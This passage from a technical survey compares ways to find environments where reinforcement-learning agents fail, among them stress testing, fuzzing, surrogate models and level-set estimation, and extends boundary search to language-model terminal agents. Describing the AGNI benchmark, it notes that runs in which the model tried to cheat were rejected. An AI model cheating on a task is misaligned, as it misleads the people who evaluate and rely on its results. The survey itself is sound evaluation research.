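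| Method | Score used | Average success on stored maps |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Level Replay | MaxMC | 0.84 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.97 |
| Sampling For Learnability | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.59 |

The robot had already mastered most of the maps that were estimated to have high regret. The estimate was at fault, since ranking solvable maps by failure rate, which is almost the same as true regret, worked well. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also conclude that existing estimates fail to identify challenging environments. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, outperformed the existing estimates. When they combined it with a new way of generating environments, its advantage was clearest in large environments.

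As a test objective, MaxMC also cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that this agent alone fails to solve. If the agent has never succeeded in an environment, R_max is 0, so the score is about 0 in both cases. A tester looking for serious faults therefore has good reason to accept the extra work of using a reference agent.

### Intermediate success

The third method in the table, Sampling For Learnability, is Rutherford and colleagues' own. It avoids regret altogether and ranks environments by

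$$p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the agent's success rate. They took the formula from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues. One reading is that *p* is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement. The score peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. In the example it is 0.02 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.09 for C and 0 for D. Training on the highest-scoring maps made the robot more reliable on its worst maps than Prioritised Level Replay, ACCEL or random maps did. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted the same score for selecting generated environments, citing the poor performance of regret estimates.

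This objective has a drawback for finding faults in a single agent. If the agent always failed in C, where the reference agent nearly always succeeds, C would be an even more important discovery, but its score would drop from 0.09 to 0.

The formula is much better suited to telling agents apart. Suppose an agent's chance of success, *p*, is a logistic function of its skill, as in standard models of school examinations. A small loss of skill Δ then lowers *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, while the standard deviation of a single outcome is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so the number of episodes needed to detect the loss is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Detecting it would take about 12 times as many episodes in A as in B, and about 2.7 times as many in C as in B. If a mutant is like a healthy agent with slightly less skill, environments like B are the best place to kill it.

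The score needs neither a reference agent nor a probability model, but a tester has to estimate *p* from repeated episodes. In ten episodes, the agent has a 35% chance of never succeeding in C, and C would then score zero. Without randomness in the policy or the simulator, every environment scores zero. A tester with 20 healthy agents could instead use the fraction of agents that succeed. For tasks without a clear success or failure, such as scoring points in LunarLander, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the rewards. This variance could mislead a tester if it came from random gusts of wind that no skill could overcome.

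### Widening a range

*Automatic domain randomization* adjusts the range of each environment parameter instead of ranking individual environments. OpenAI developed it for a robot hand and described it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Each parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot, and gradually gains a range from φᴸ to φᴴ. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter to an end of its range, draws the others at random from theirs, and runs the policy. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is at least an upper threshold t_H, the end moves outward by a fixed step. If it is at most a lower threshold t_L, the end moves inward. The policy trains on environments from the current ranges throughout.

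OpenAI measured the overall width of *d* ranges by their entropy:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

so e^ℋ is the geometric mean of the widths. On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, the team tested policies on the real hand ten times each, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row:

| Policy | Entropy | Geometric mean width | Average successes on the real hand |
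|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | −0.348 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 0.87 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 1.13 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 1.48 | 32.0 |

The "large" policy and the one with hand-chosen ranges both trained for about 14 days, so the difference between 13.3 and 2.7 comes from the environments. The largest policy also had more training, which probably explains part of its lead.

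The entropy in the first row comes from using the method as a test. The team froze the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges and ran the algorithm until the ranges stopped moving, which gave an upper bound on how much variation that policy tolerated. This is a boundary search that takes small steps instead of bisecting.

The gap between the thresholds makes the result depend on where the search starts. Suppose A, B and C lie along one parameter, success changes linearly between them, and the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.4. A range that grows from E0 stops soon after 1.2 standard deviations, where success drops below 0.8. A range that starts at 4 standard deviations shrinks to about 2.8, where success rises above 0.4. Every endpoint between 1.2 and 2.8 is stable, including B. The gap is useful in training because it stops the range from shifting with every noisy result. A tester could run the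 search from both directions and report both endpoints.

The algorithm fixes only one parameter at its limit at a time, so it never requires the agent to succeed with all of them at their limits together. It also has no measure of plausibility. The parameter ranges start from values based on a real robot, but after that only the agent's performance determines how far they extend.

### The likeliest failure

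*Adaptive stress testing* puts plausibility into the objective itself. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, argue that a search can almost always find some failure. An oncoming car, for example, can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. They therefore look for the most likely series of events that ends in failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in F$$

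where x_t is a disturbance at step *t*, such as a gust of wind or another driver's action, s_t is the state and *F* is the set of failures.

The four environments have fixed parameters instead of a series of disturbances, but the same principle applies. Suppose the distance from normal, z, has a Gaussian distribution, so its probability density is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and a success rate below 0.5 counts as failure. C and D both count as failures, and D is the likelier one because its density is 33 times as high. But D is unsolvable, so if unsolvable cases are excluded, only C is left. The definition of failure matters just as much. If failure meant a success rate below 0.7, the choice would be B, whose density is about 400 times that of C.

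Lee and colleagues built their method for testing, so the agent under test stays fixed and reinforcement learning trains the adversary. At each step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, it receives a bonus if it caused a failure, or a penalty based on how far it was from causing one, such as the gap between two aircraft. If the penalty is too small, the search may favor likely environments without a failure. The logarithms of the relative densities for A and D are about −0.1 and −4.5. With no bonus and a penalty of 3 for environments without a failure, A scores −3.1, which is higher than D's −4.5. With a penalty of 10, A scores −10.1, so D scores higher.

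Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, also warn that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never find a failure. They use Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks where rewards give little guidance. It found failures of a simulated car at a pedestrian crossing without using miss distance, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

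Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, the system told all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it.

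In some other failures, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. These failures are even rarer than the probability model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier warnings of nearby traffic that real pilots receive.

This objective uses the model in the region where it is hardest to check. With a normal distribution, about one environment in 370 lies 3 or more standard deviations from the average. A tester with a few hundred measurements therefore has almost no data on environments as unusual as C and D, and has to assume a shape for the tail. If the true distribution has heavier tails, such as Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, D's density is three times that of C instead of 33 times. Density also depends on the scale the tester uses for a parameter. If the logarithm of a mass has a normal distribution with a standard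 deviation of 1, the density is highest at the median mass on the logarithmic scale but at 37% of the median on the ordinary scale.

Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which runs two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline. The adversary gains when the first system fails and loses when the baseline does. This combines likelihood with a form of regret, and in the example it would favour C over D because the reference agent succeeds there. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, in 2,700 encounters, keeping the ten best paths from each:

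| System under test | Baseline | Near-collisions in 27,000 paths | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The newer system failed less often, as it did in ordinary random simulations. The search still found ten encounters in which the newer system had a near-collision that the older one would have avoided, sometimes by issuing its advice earlier.

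### A set of best trade-offs

A tester who does not want to decide in advance how much plausibility to give up for difficulty can keep every environment in the *Pareto set*. An environment is in this set if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If regret measures difficulty and distance from normal measures implausibility, the set contains A, B and C. D is excluded because A and B both have higher regret and are closer to normal.

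The set changes if the tester uses failure rate instead of regret. D has a higher failure rate than C and is closer to normal, so C drops out and the set becomes A, B and D. A validity check after the search would remove D but would not restore C, the most serious real weakness. Solvability therefore has to be part of the search.

A common alternative is to combine the measures into one score. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) does this with a reward that depends on both the severity and likelihood of a failure. If the score is regret minus λ times the distance, the choice is C when λ is below 0.215, B when it is between 0.215 and 0.24, and A when it is higher. The range for B is so narrow that most testers would miss it. If the reference agent's measured success in B were 0.94 instead of 0.97, no value of λ would select B.

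Squaring the distance, which corresponds to using the logarithm of a normal density, gives B a much wider range, from 0.036 to 0.096. The Pareto set stays the same, because squaring does not change the order of the distances. The Pareto set is therefore safer to use when the tester trusts that order but not the exact distances.

A tester deciding whether to release an agent might prefer to multiply regret by relative density, which estimates how much avoidable failure each kind of environment would contribute once the agent is in use. The products are 0.009 for A, 0.050 for B, 0.0003 for C and 0 for D, so B matters most. A failure in C would have to be about 190 times as harmful as one in B to matter equally. This calculation depends heavily on the assumed tail of the distribution, so it is more trustworthy for B than for C.

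### Scoring a frozen agent

Errors in these scores do less harm in training than in testing. If a training method overrates an environment, the agent wastes a few episodes there before the method scores it again. A tester who overrates the same environment may report it as a weakness of the agent. As with repeated significance tests, this risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a tester runs an agent for ten episodes in each of 10,000 environments exactly like A. The agent's true success rate is 98% in every environment, but in about 160 of them it will succeed eight times or fewer.

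Rutherford and colleagues guard against this when evaluating their trained agents. They run each agent for ten episodes on 10,000 random solvable maps, select the maps where it did worst, then run it again on those maps and report only the new results. The same precaution would work with any of the objectives above, and it needs new episodes only for the environments the search selects.

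## Which search methods work when there are many parameters?

A search needs a way to propose useful environments as well as an objective to rank them. With two parameters, a grid or a few bisections is enough. But several studies use a simulated humanoid robot that starts each episode from 47 numbers, which set the positions and speeds of its joints. Testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would take 2⁴⁷ environments, or about 140 trillion.

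### What a search along the axes misses

Bisecting along each axis is still feasible. The 47 parameters have 94 directions, and with eight tests per direction and 200 episodes per test, the search would take about 150,000 episodes. But each test varies only one parameter and leaves the other 46 at their defaults, while in real use many parameters vary at once.

Suppose each parameter can move by up to 1 unit either way, and rewards shift once an environment is more than 3 units from E0 in a straight line. No single change reaches that far, so all 94 searches would find no shift. Changing parameters in pairs wouldn't help, since two changes of 1 unit move the environment only about 1.4 units from E0. But an environment with all 47 values drawn at random is typically about 4 units away, and more than 99% of such environments would lie beyond the boundary.

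Parameters can also interact. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, and varied eight settings, including the object's friction and mass. From the results, Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of *m* kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

The arm needs a friction of 0.41 for a 50-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object. Above about 1.4 kilograms, it needs more than 1.2, the highest friction in the tests. A search that varied only friction could therefore find a boundary at 0.41, at 0.82, or not at all, depending on the object's mass.

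### Random testing and fuzzing

The simplest alternative is to draw all the parameters at random. This requires no computation between tests and no assumptions about how parameters combine. *Fuzzing* is meant to improve on this by using the results of earlier tests. A typical fuzzer keeps a pool of test cases, picks a promising one, makes a small random change to it (a *mutation*), runs the result and keeps it if it looks useful.

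Kang and colleagues gave random testing and five purpose-built methods 12 hours each in three environments and repeated every run five times. The methods could change 1 parameter in MountainCar, 15 in BipedalWalker and 63 of the 66 in CARLA. The table gives the average number of crashes, counting only tests that the validation policy passed, with the standard deviation for CARLA.

| Method | What guides it | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
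|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 ± 7 |
| MDPFuzz | how much small changes to a case affect its reward | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 ± 160 |
| QDFuzz | low reward within each kind of behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 ± 133 |
| G-Model | a generative model of normal cases, steered towards unusual ones | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 ± 18 |
| CureFuzz | a neural network's prediction error, as a sign of novelty | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 ± 58 |
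| SeqDivFuzz | how different an episode is from earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 ± 52 |

QDFuzz uses *quality-diversity search*, which sorts cases by the behaviour they produce and looks for the worst result for each kind of behaviour. MDPFuzz originally also used a statistical model to favour cases that led to unfamiliar states. A later replication found that simpler rules often worked better, so Kang and colleagues tested the updated version of MDPFuzz.

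The number of crashes a method finds depends on how many tests it can run in 12 hours and what share of them end in a crash. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran 445,000 tests and QDFuzz only 132,000, but 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with 1.8% for random testing. CARLA is so slow that the time spent choosing tests hardly mattered, and every method ran between 1,900 and 2,400 tests.

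Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance becomes more important as tasks get more complex. The slower simulator probably explains part of this. Crashes were not harder to find in the larger space, since random testing crashed the agent in 6.6% of tests on CARLA and 0.9% on MountainCar. MDPFuzz's advantage over random testing did grow, with a crash rate 1.4 times as high on MountainCar, 1.8 times on BipedalWalker and 2.3 times on CARLA. QDFuzz's crash rate was 1.3, 3.1 and 1.4 times that of random testing on the same tasks, which shows no such trend.

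The CARLA results are also very noisy. MDPFuzz's lead of 134 crashes has a standard error of about 72, and an ordinary *t*-test gives p ≈ 0.13. Kang and colleagues rank MDPFuzz significantly above every other method, but with five runs their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.06 in a single environment, so the ranking must be based on all three environments together. On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, which is also the number of starting cases it received. It drops starting cases quickly and ran out of them within eight hours, so the count probably reflects how it drops cases more than how many crashes it could have found.

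More crashes don't necessarily mean more weaknesses. Two crashes count as different if either the starting case or the agent's path differs, so thousands of them may have the same cause. Kang and colleagues therefore grouped the crashes by the agent's path. On CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into 2.0 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz's crashes fell into 16.4 groups, compared with 15.8 for random testing and 13.0 for MDPFuzz.

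Grouping by test case instead of path gives random testing a score of 2.0 in every environment. This score probably understates the variety of its test cases, which are evenly spread and so don't form clusters.

SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes on BipedalWalker, but they were the most useful for repairing the agent. After further training on them, the agent crashed less often under all six methods, by 2% to 80%. Training on crashes from any of the other five methods left the crash rate unchanged or higher under at least one method.

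### Agents that almost never fail

Many fuzzers use low reward as a sign that a failure is near. Lin and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for strong agents, whose rewards are high almost everywhere. In CartPole, for example, every passing test scores 500. Low rewards can also occur away from failures. In LunarLander, some of the lowest-scoring passes came from the middle of the range of starting pushes, while the failures were near its edge.

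Prior Random Testing (PRT) ignores rewards and spreads its tests out. Suppose a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. PRT would choose a value at or near 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test. The midpoint of the widest gap between tests, 0.5, is only 0.2 from the nearest test. With several parameters, PRT first sets the one with the widest gap, keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that parameter, and repeats the process for the next.

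PRT therefore tends to start at the edges of the search limits, where Lin and colleagues expect most tasks to be hardest. For MountainCar they moved this priority to the middle of the valley. They trained agents that failed fewer than 0.3% of random tests, then counted the tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Parameters | PRT | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality-diversity |
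|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| LunarLander | 2 | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

Random testing beat all three guided methods in CartPole and LunarLander. MDPFuzz did by far the best in MountainCar, where passing tests with low scores surround the failures and lead the search towards them. On Humanoid, PRT's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

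The comparison favors MDPFuzz and CureFuzz in that both started with 2,000 randomly chosen passing tests, which the table does not seem to count. Running 2,000 random tests on the CartPole agent would reveal four or five failures. But the comparison also favors PRT, which had a human's guess about where the task was hardest. In MountainCar the guess was slightly off, since the failures lay to one side of the middle, and PRT needed more tests there than in CartPole or LunarLander.

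Starting at the edges makes sense only if the limits are reasonable. Lin and colleagues had checked theirs, but if a tester let gravity or mass vary widely, PRT would start with some of the least plausible environments in the range.

### Predicting failures from training logs

When one simulation takes tens of seconds, it can be worth predicting the result with a model, called a *surrogate*, instead of running the simulation. Testers often already have the data to train one, because many agents train in thousands of varied environments and the training log can record which ones they failed. INDAGO, the tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), trains a small neural network on this log to predict failure from an environment's parameters. It leaves out the earliest episodes because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.

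INDAGO then searches for environments with a high predicted chance of failure. It uses either hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps the best result, or a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines a population of environments. Both can start from environments in which the agent failed during training. INDAGO can choose what to change by calculating which parameter most affects the prediction. It runs only the final candidate in the simulator.

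The predictions were poor. In a parking task, only 24% of the failures that the network predicted were real, and it caught only 17% of the real ones. They were still good enough to guide a search. The table shows the average number of failures in 100 environments, with both searches starting from training failures:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
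| Highest prediction in a large random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying failures from the training log | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Biagiola and Tonella also trained the agents further on the tests they had failed, and the agents learned to pass them all, so the tests were solvable. But on Parking, replaying old failures worked better than either search, so it is unclear how many of INDAGO's failures were new.

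In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this on the same three tasks. With their own surrogate, a genetic algorithm that started from training failures found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 driving tests, but 33.0 of those failures were exact copies of ones in the log. INDAGO's 42 driving failures came from the same kind of search, so they may include many copies too.

They also found that training logs go out of date. When they reran the logged environments with the finished agent, the result changed in 2.0% of cases on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on driving. These percentages are low because most logged episodes were passes, but about 60% of the recorded failures on Parking and Humanoid became passes, as did nearly 40% on driving. Later training explains only some of the changes. On Humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures, which suggests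 that chance decided many of the results.

DreamTest, the surrogate that Xu and colleagues developed, is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a situation will unfold step by step. It learns from every step in the training log instead of only the final results. Given a new environment, it alternates between predicting the agent's next action and the state that follows until the episode ends. It repeats this several times with some randomness and averages the predicted chance of failure. In driving, DreamTest scored 0.39 on a scale where a perfect ranking of failures scores 1, but only 0.18 when it predicted failure without simulating the episode.

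For the main comparison, each method proposed 50 environments, and Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not in the log. The surrogates in this table are averages of ten models, each with the search that suited it best:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| MDPFuzz and random testing | below 1 | at most 4 | below 1 |

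The surrogates do not differ significantly on Humanoid. On driving, the simplest search worked best. It scored 3,000 random environments and ran the top 50, finding 12.2 new failures, compared with 3.8 for the genetic algorithm.

MDPFuzz does badly here and very well in Kang and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible because a fuzzer learns by running tests, and it learns very little from 50 runs. With a fast simulator, it can run hundreds of thousands of tests, and building world models may then not be worth the effort. Each model takes between 20 minutes and an hour to train, and DreamTest's best results used ten models.

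*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO's surrogate-based search with a second objective, distance from the tests already chosen. The extended tool, INDAGO-Nexus, keeps the best trade-offs between the two objectives and usually picks the one where a small gain on either would mean a large loss on the other. Over 50 runs on Parking, it found a median of 7 kinds of failure, compared with INDAGO's 5, but fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). It found 5.5 kinds on driving, compared with INDAGO's 3, and both tools found one kind on Humanoid.

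INDAGO-Nexus also found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner. However, INDAGO's times hardly varied between runs, with a median of 150.53 and an interquartile range of 0.03 on Parking. Those times were probably set by a fixed search budget rather than by the difficulty of finding a failure.

### Level-set estimation

All of these methods look for failures, but a boundary search needs environments where the loss of reward is close to a chosen margin. *Level-set estimation* is designed for this kind of problem. It uses a limited number of noisy measurements to find where an unknown function crosses a threshold.

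The usual surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction μ(E) and a standard deviation σ(E) for any untested environment. The standard deviation is small near earlier tests and grows with distance from them. If the margin is δ, a common rule called Straddle runs the environment with the highest value of

$$1.96\,\sigma(E) - |\mu(E) - \delta|$$

This favours environments whose predicted loss is near the margin or very uncertain. Suppose the margin is 20 points and the model makes these predictions:

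| Environment | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | 95% range | Verdict so far | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 3 | −1 to 11 | unshifted | −9 |
| Q | 22 | 6 | 10 to 34 | unknown | 10 |
| R | 60 | 15 | 31 to 89 | shifted | −11 |
| S | 30 | 12 | 6 to 54 | unknown | 14 |

A search for failures would run R, even though the model already predicts with high confidence that rewards have shifted there. Straddle selects S because testing S would resolve more uncertainty than testing Q, even though S's prediction is farther from the margin.

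*Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) proposes looking one step ahead and picking the test that should add most to the region where the function is confidently above the threshold. In its experiments, this made better use of a small number of samples than existing rules. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) applies the idea to safety, where the unknown function is the probability of failure and the aim is to find the settings at which that probability is acceptably low. One of its examples is a pendulum. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019) reduces the computation the method needs.

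Having many parameters remains a problem. In the earlier example with 47 parameters, the nearest of 1,000 random tests would typically be about 4 units from any new environment, roughly as far away as E0. The model would have little to base its prediction on, unless only a few parameters mattered and it could learn to ignore the rest.

Mapping the whole boundary would be impossible with many parameters. If each parameter is divided into ten steps, a boundary passes through about ten cells of a grid with two parameters, but roughly 10⁴⁶ cells of a grid with 47. A tester can at best find a varied sample of boundary environments.

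### From failures to boundary environments

The easiest way to get such a sample is to combine random testing with bisection. A tester draws a random environment, checks whether rewards have shifted there, and if so bisects along the straight line between it and E0. This takes about eight tests however many parameters there are. In the 47-parameter example, where searching along the axes found nothing, nearly every random draw would lead to a boundary environment.

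The search could also start from a failure found by a fuzzer or a surrogate, which would lead to the boundary in directions where the agent is weak. If the failures are all alike, as MDPFuzz's were on CARLA, the boundary environments will probably be alike too. Lin and colleagues found that failures often form solid blocks, but that some lie scattered among passing tests. Bisection can find the edge of a block but will usually miss an isolated failure.

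Evolutionary methods need a new objective. They could minimise the difference between the average loss and the margin while keeping the environments far apart. DeepJanus does something similar, but for one system at a time rather than a group of reinforcement-learning agents.

Surrogates need more extensive changes because they would have to predict the size of the loss, whereas DreamTest's score only ranks environments by how likely they are to fail. One version of INDAGO comes closer by predicting how near the agent came to failing. For agents with few useful failures in their logs, this version found 12 failures on Humanoid and 10 on driving, while the ordinary version found 3 on each.

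*WorldFailBench* (2026) can be used to check whether a world model is accurate enough. It takes pairs of similar conditions between which a robot's success rate changes, and measures whether the model predicts the direction and size of the change correctly. Suppose the success rate falls from 90% to 20%, but the model predicts a fall from 60% to 50%. The model gets the direction right, which may be enough for ranking. But its error in the size of the fall is 60 percentage points, so a boundary based on the model could be far from the real one.

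Training logs are also limited to conditions that varied during training, such as the positions of parked cars. If an agent always trained under the same gravity, its log has no data on other values, so the tester has to run new simulations to train the surrogate.

Kim's robot-arm study comes closest to testing boundary-focused sampling with many parameters. After 10,000 random runs with one arm, Kim divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten parts and kept the parts where the arm succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. Kim then did another 10,000 runs in the region where these parts overlapped. A model trained on both sets rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4% with the first set alone. Doubling the data with more random runs might have helped as much.

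The region is also only loosely related to the boundary. A success rate of 50% for a range of masses could mean that half the environments in it are easy and half are impossible. Kim took 30% of the new runs from environments with friction below 0.3 and a mass of at least 0.5 kilograms. The fitted formula puts the boundary for those masses at a friction of 0.56 or more, so these runs were well inside the failure region.

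Kim tested a scripted controller and defined the boundary as a 50% success rate. AlphaTest searched for a boundary with up to four parameters, but its agents kept learning. Nobody seems to have searched over dozens of parameters for reward-distribution shifts in a group of healthy agents.

One obstacle is that fuzzers and surrogates usually test a single agent, but each shift test takes 200 episodes. At the speed of Kang and colleagues' random testing, generating one boundary environment in CARLA would take about eight hours. In BipedalWalker, with 15 parameters, generating a hundred boundary environments would take a little over four hours once the 20 agents were trained.

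## Can the method be used on language-model agents?

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a task, issues commands or calls other programs (its *tools*), reads the results and continues until it declares the task finished. Many such agents work in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands. Most parts of a boundary search have a counterpart here:

| Part of the method | CartPole | Language-model agent |
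|---|---|---|
| Training environment, E0 | standard cart and pole | the unmodified task |
| Environment parameter | mass of the pole | share of tool calls that fail, time limit, changed files, misleading documents |
| Reward | points per episode | share of repeated runs that complete the task |
| Healthy agents | 20 agents with different training seeds | repeated runs of a chosen baseline model |
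| Mutant | agent trained with a planted fault | the same model with a known handicap |

Two of these translations are approximate. A language model learns from a huge range of text and tasks, so E0 here means the task before anyone changed it. Hardly anyone can afford to train a large model 20 times, so a tester instead runs one model repeatedly, and the runs differ because its output is partly random. The result therefore applies to that model, not to the training method that produced it. If the developer updates a hosted model halfway through the search, even the baseline changes.

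### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the baseline model completes the original task in 18 of 20 runs and a changed version of it in 12 of 20. This drop from 90% to 60% isn't significant at the 5% level, because Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.065. With 11 successes instead of 12, p would be 0.031. Detecting a true drop from 90% to 60% with 80% power takes about 38 runs of each version, and detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 219.

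Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, audited the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of difficult terminal tasks. The records show $105,933 of spending on about 25,900 agent runs, or roughly $4 each. Suppose a tester wants to find, to within 10 percentage points, what share of failing tool calls an agent can tolerate, up to a limit of 80%. The search tests the limit and three midpoints. With 38 runs for each test and 38 for the original task, it takes 190 runs. At roughly $4 each, these runs cost nearly $800 for one parameter of one task.

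### Changes without a midpoint

Bisection works for the share of failing calls and for time limits because both are numbers. The number of misleading documents is a riskier choice because a single false document might fool an agent that would notice contradictions among ten, which would create more than one crossing.

Many realistic changes have no numerical scale, so there are no intermediate environments to test. For example, a directory either accepts new files or doesn't, and a log file uses one text encoding or another.

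Sometimes an ordered list can replace the scale. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under security policies of different strictness. Bisecting a list of these policies, ordered by strictness, would find the first level at which success drops. However, the distance between two levels has no meaning, and with only a few levels a tester might as well try them all.

A tester could also build a scale by adding changes one after another. If there are eight changes in a fixed order, and the baseline succeeds with none applied but fails with all eight, three tests would be enough to find how many changes it takes to make the baseline fail. That number would depend on the order. Each combination would also need its own solvability check, because two changes that each leave the task solvable can together make it impossible.

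Failing that, the tester can generate a pool of changes, measure the baseline's success under each, and keep those that lower it by about the chosen margin. This finds boundary environments without needing a line to search along, but every candidate needs a full set of runs.

### Terminal tasks with one broken assumption

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues built something close to such a pool in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026). Their system, AGNI, uses GPT-5.5 for every step. GPT-5.5 first attempts an ordinary terminal task eight times, and AGNI continues only if at least one run passes. The model then lists assumptions that the attempts relied on but the instructions never stated, such as that a certain directory accepts new files. To make one of these assumptions false, it proposes changes to the task, up to five in each of four categories: what the agent observes, how it can act,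 what it is allowed to do and how the environment responds. AGNI removes duplicates and weak proposals and implements the rest.

The instructions and the pass criterion stay the same, and the agent has to discover the change itself. In one task, an agent must count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In another task, a table of three software releases repeats its header row, so a script that skips only the first line counts four releases.

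AGNI then checks each changed task. A reference solution adapted to the change must pass, which shows that the task is solvable, and the original must fail, which shows that the change matters. GPT-5.5 must also pass at least one of eight new runs without help. This requirement is fairly lenient, since a task that GPT-5.5 solves only 10% of the time meets it 57% of the time. Finally, the model reviews the runs, and AGNI rejects the task if GPT-5.5 passed any run without having to adapt or tried to cheat in any run.

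Singh and colleagues selected 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections and ran seven models five times on each version. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

| Model | Endless Terminals (140 pairs) | TB-Lite (118 pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2 (87 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
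| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

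Every model did worse on the changed tasks in every collection. Scores on the original tasks poorly predicted the size of the drop. For example, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but lost to it by 12 points on the changed ones.

These drops don't show how often ordinary software changes would make an agent fail, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5, because the task set excludes tasks that it failed in all eight runs but not tasks that the other models failed. Five runs per version give little evidence about a single task. A model that passes all five original runs must fail at least four of the changed ones before Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05. Averages over a whole collection are much more reliable.

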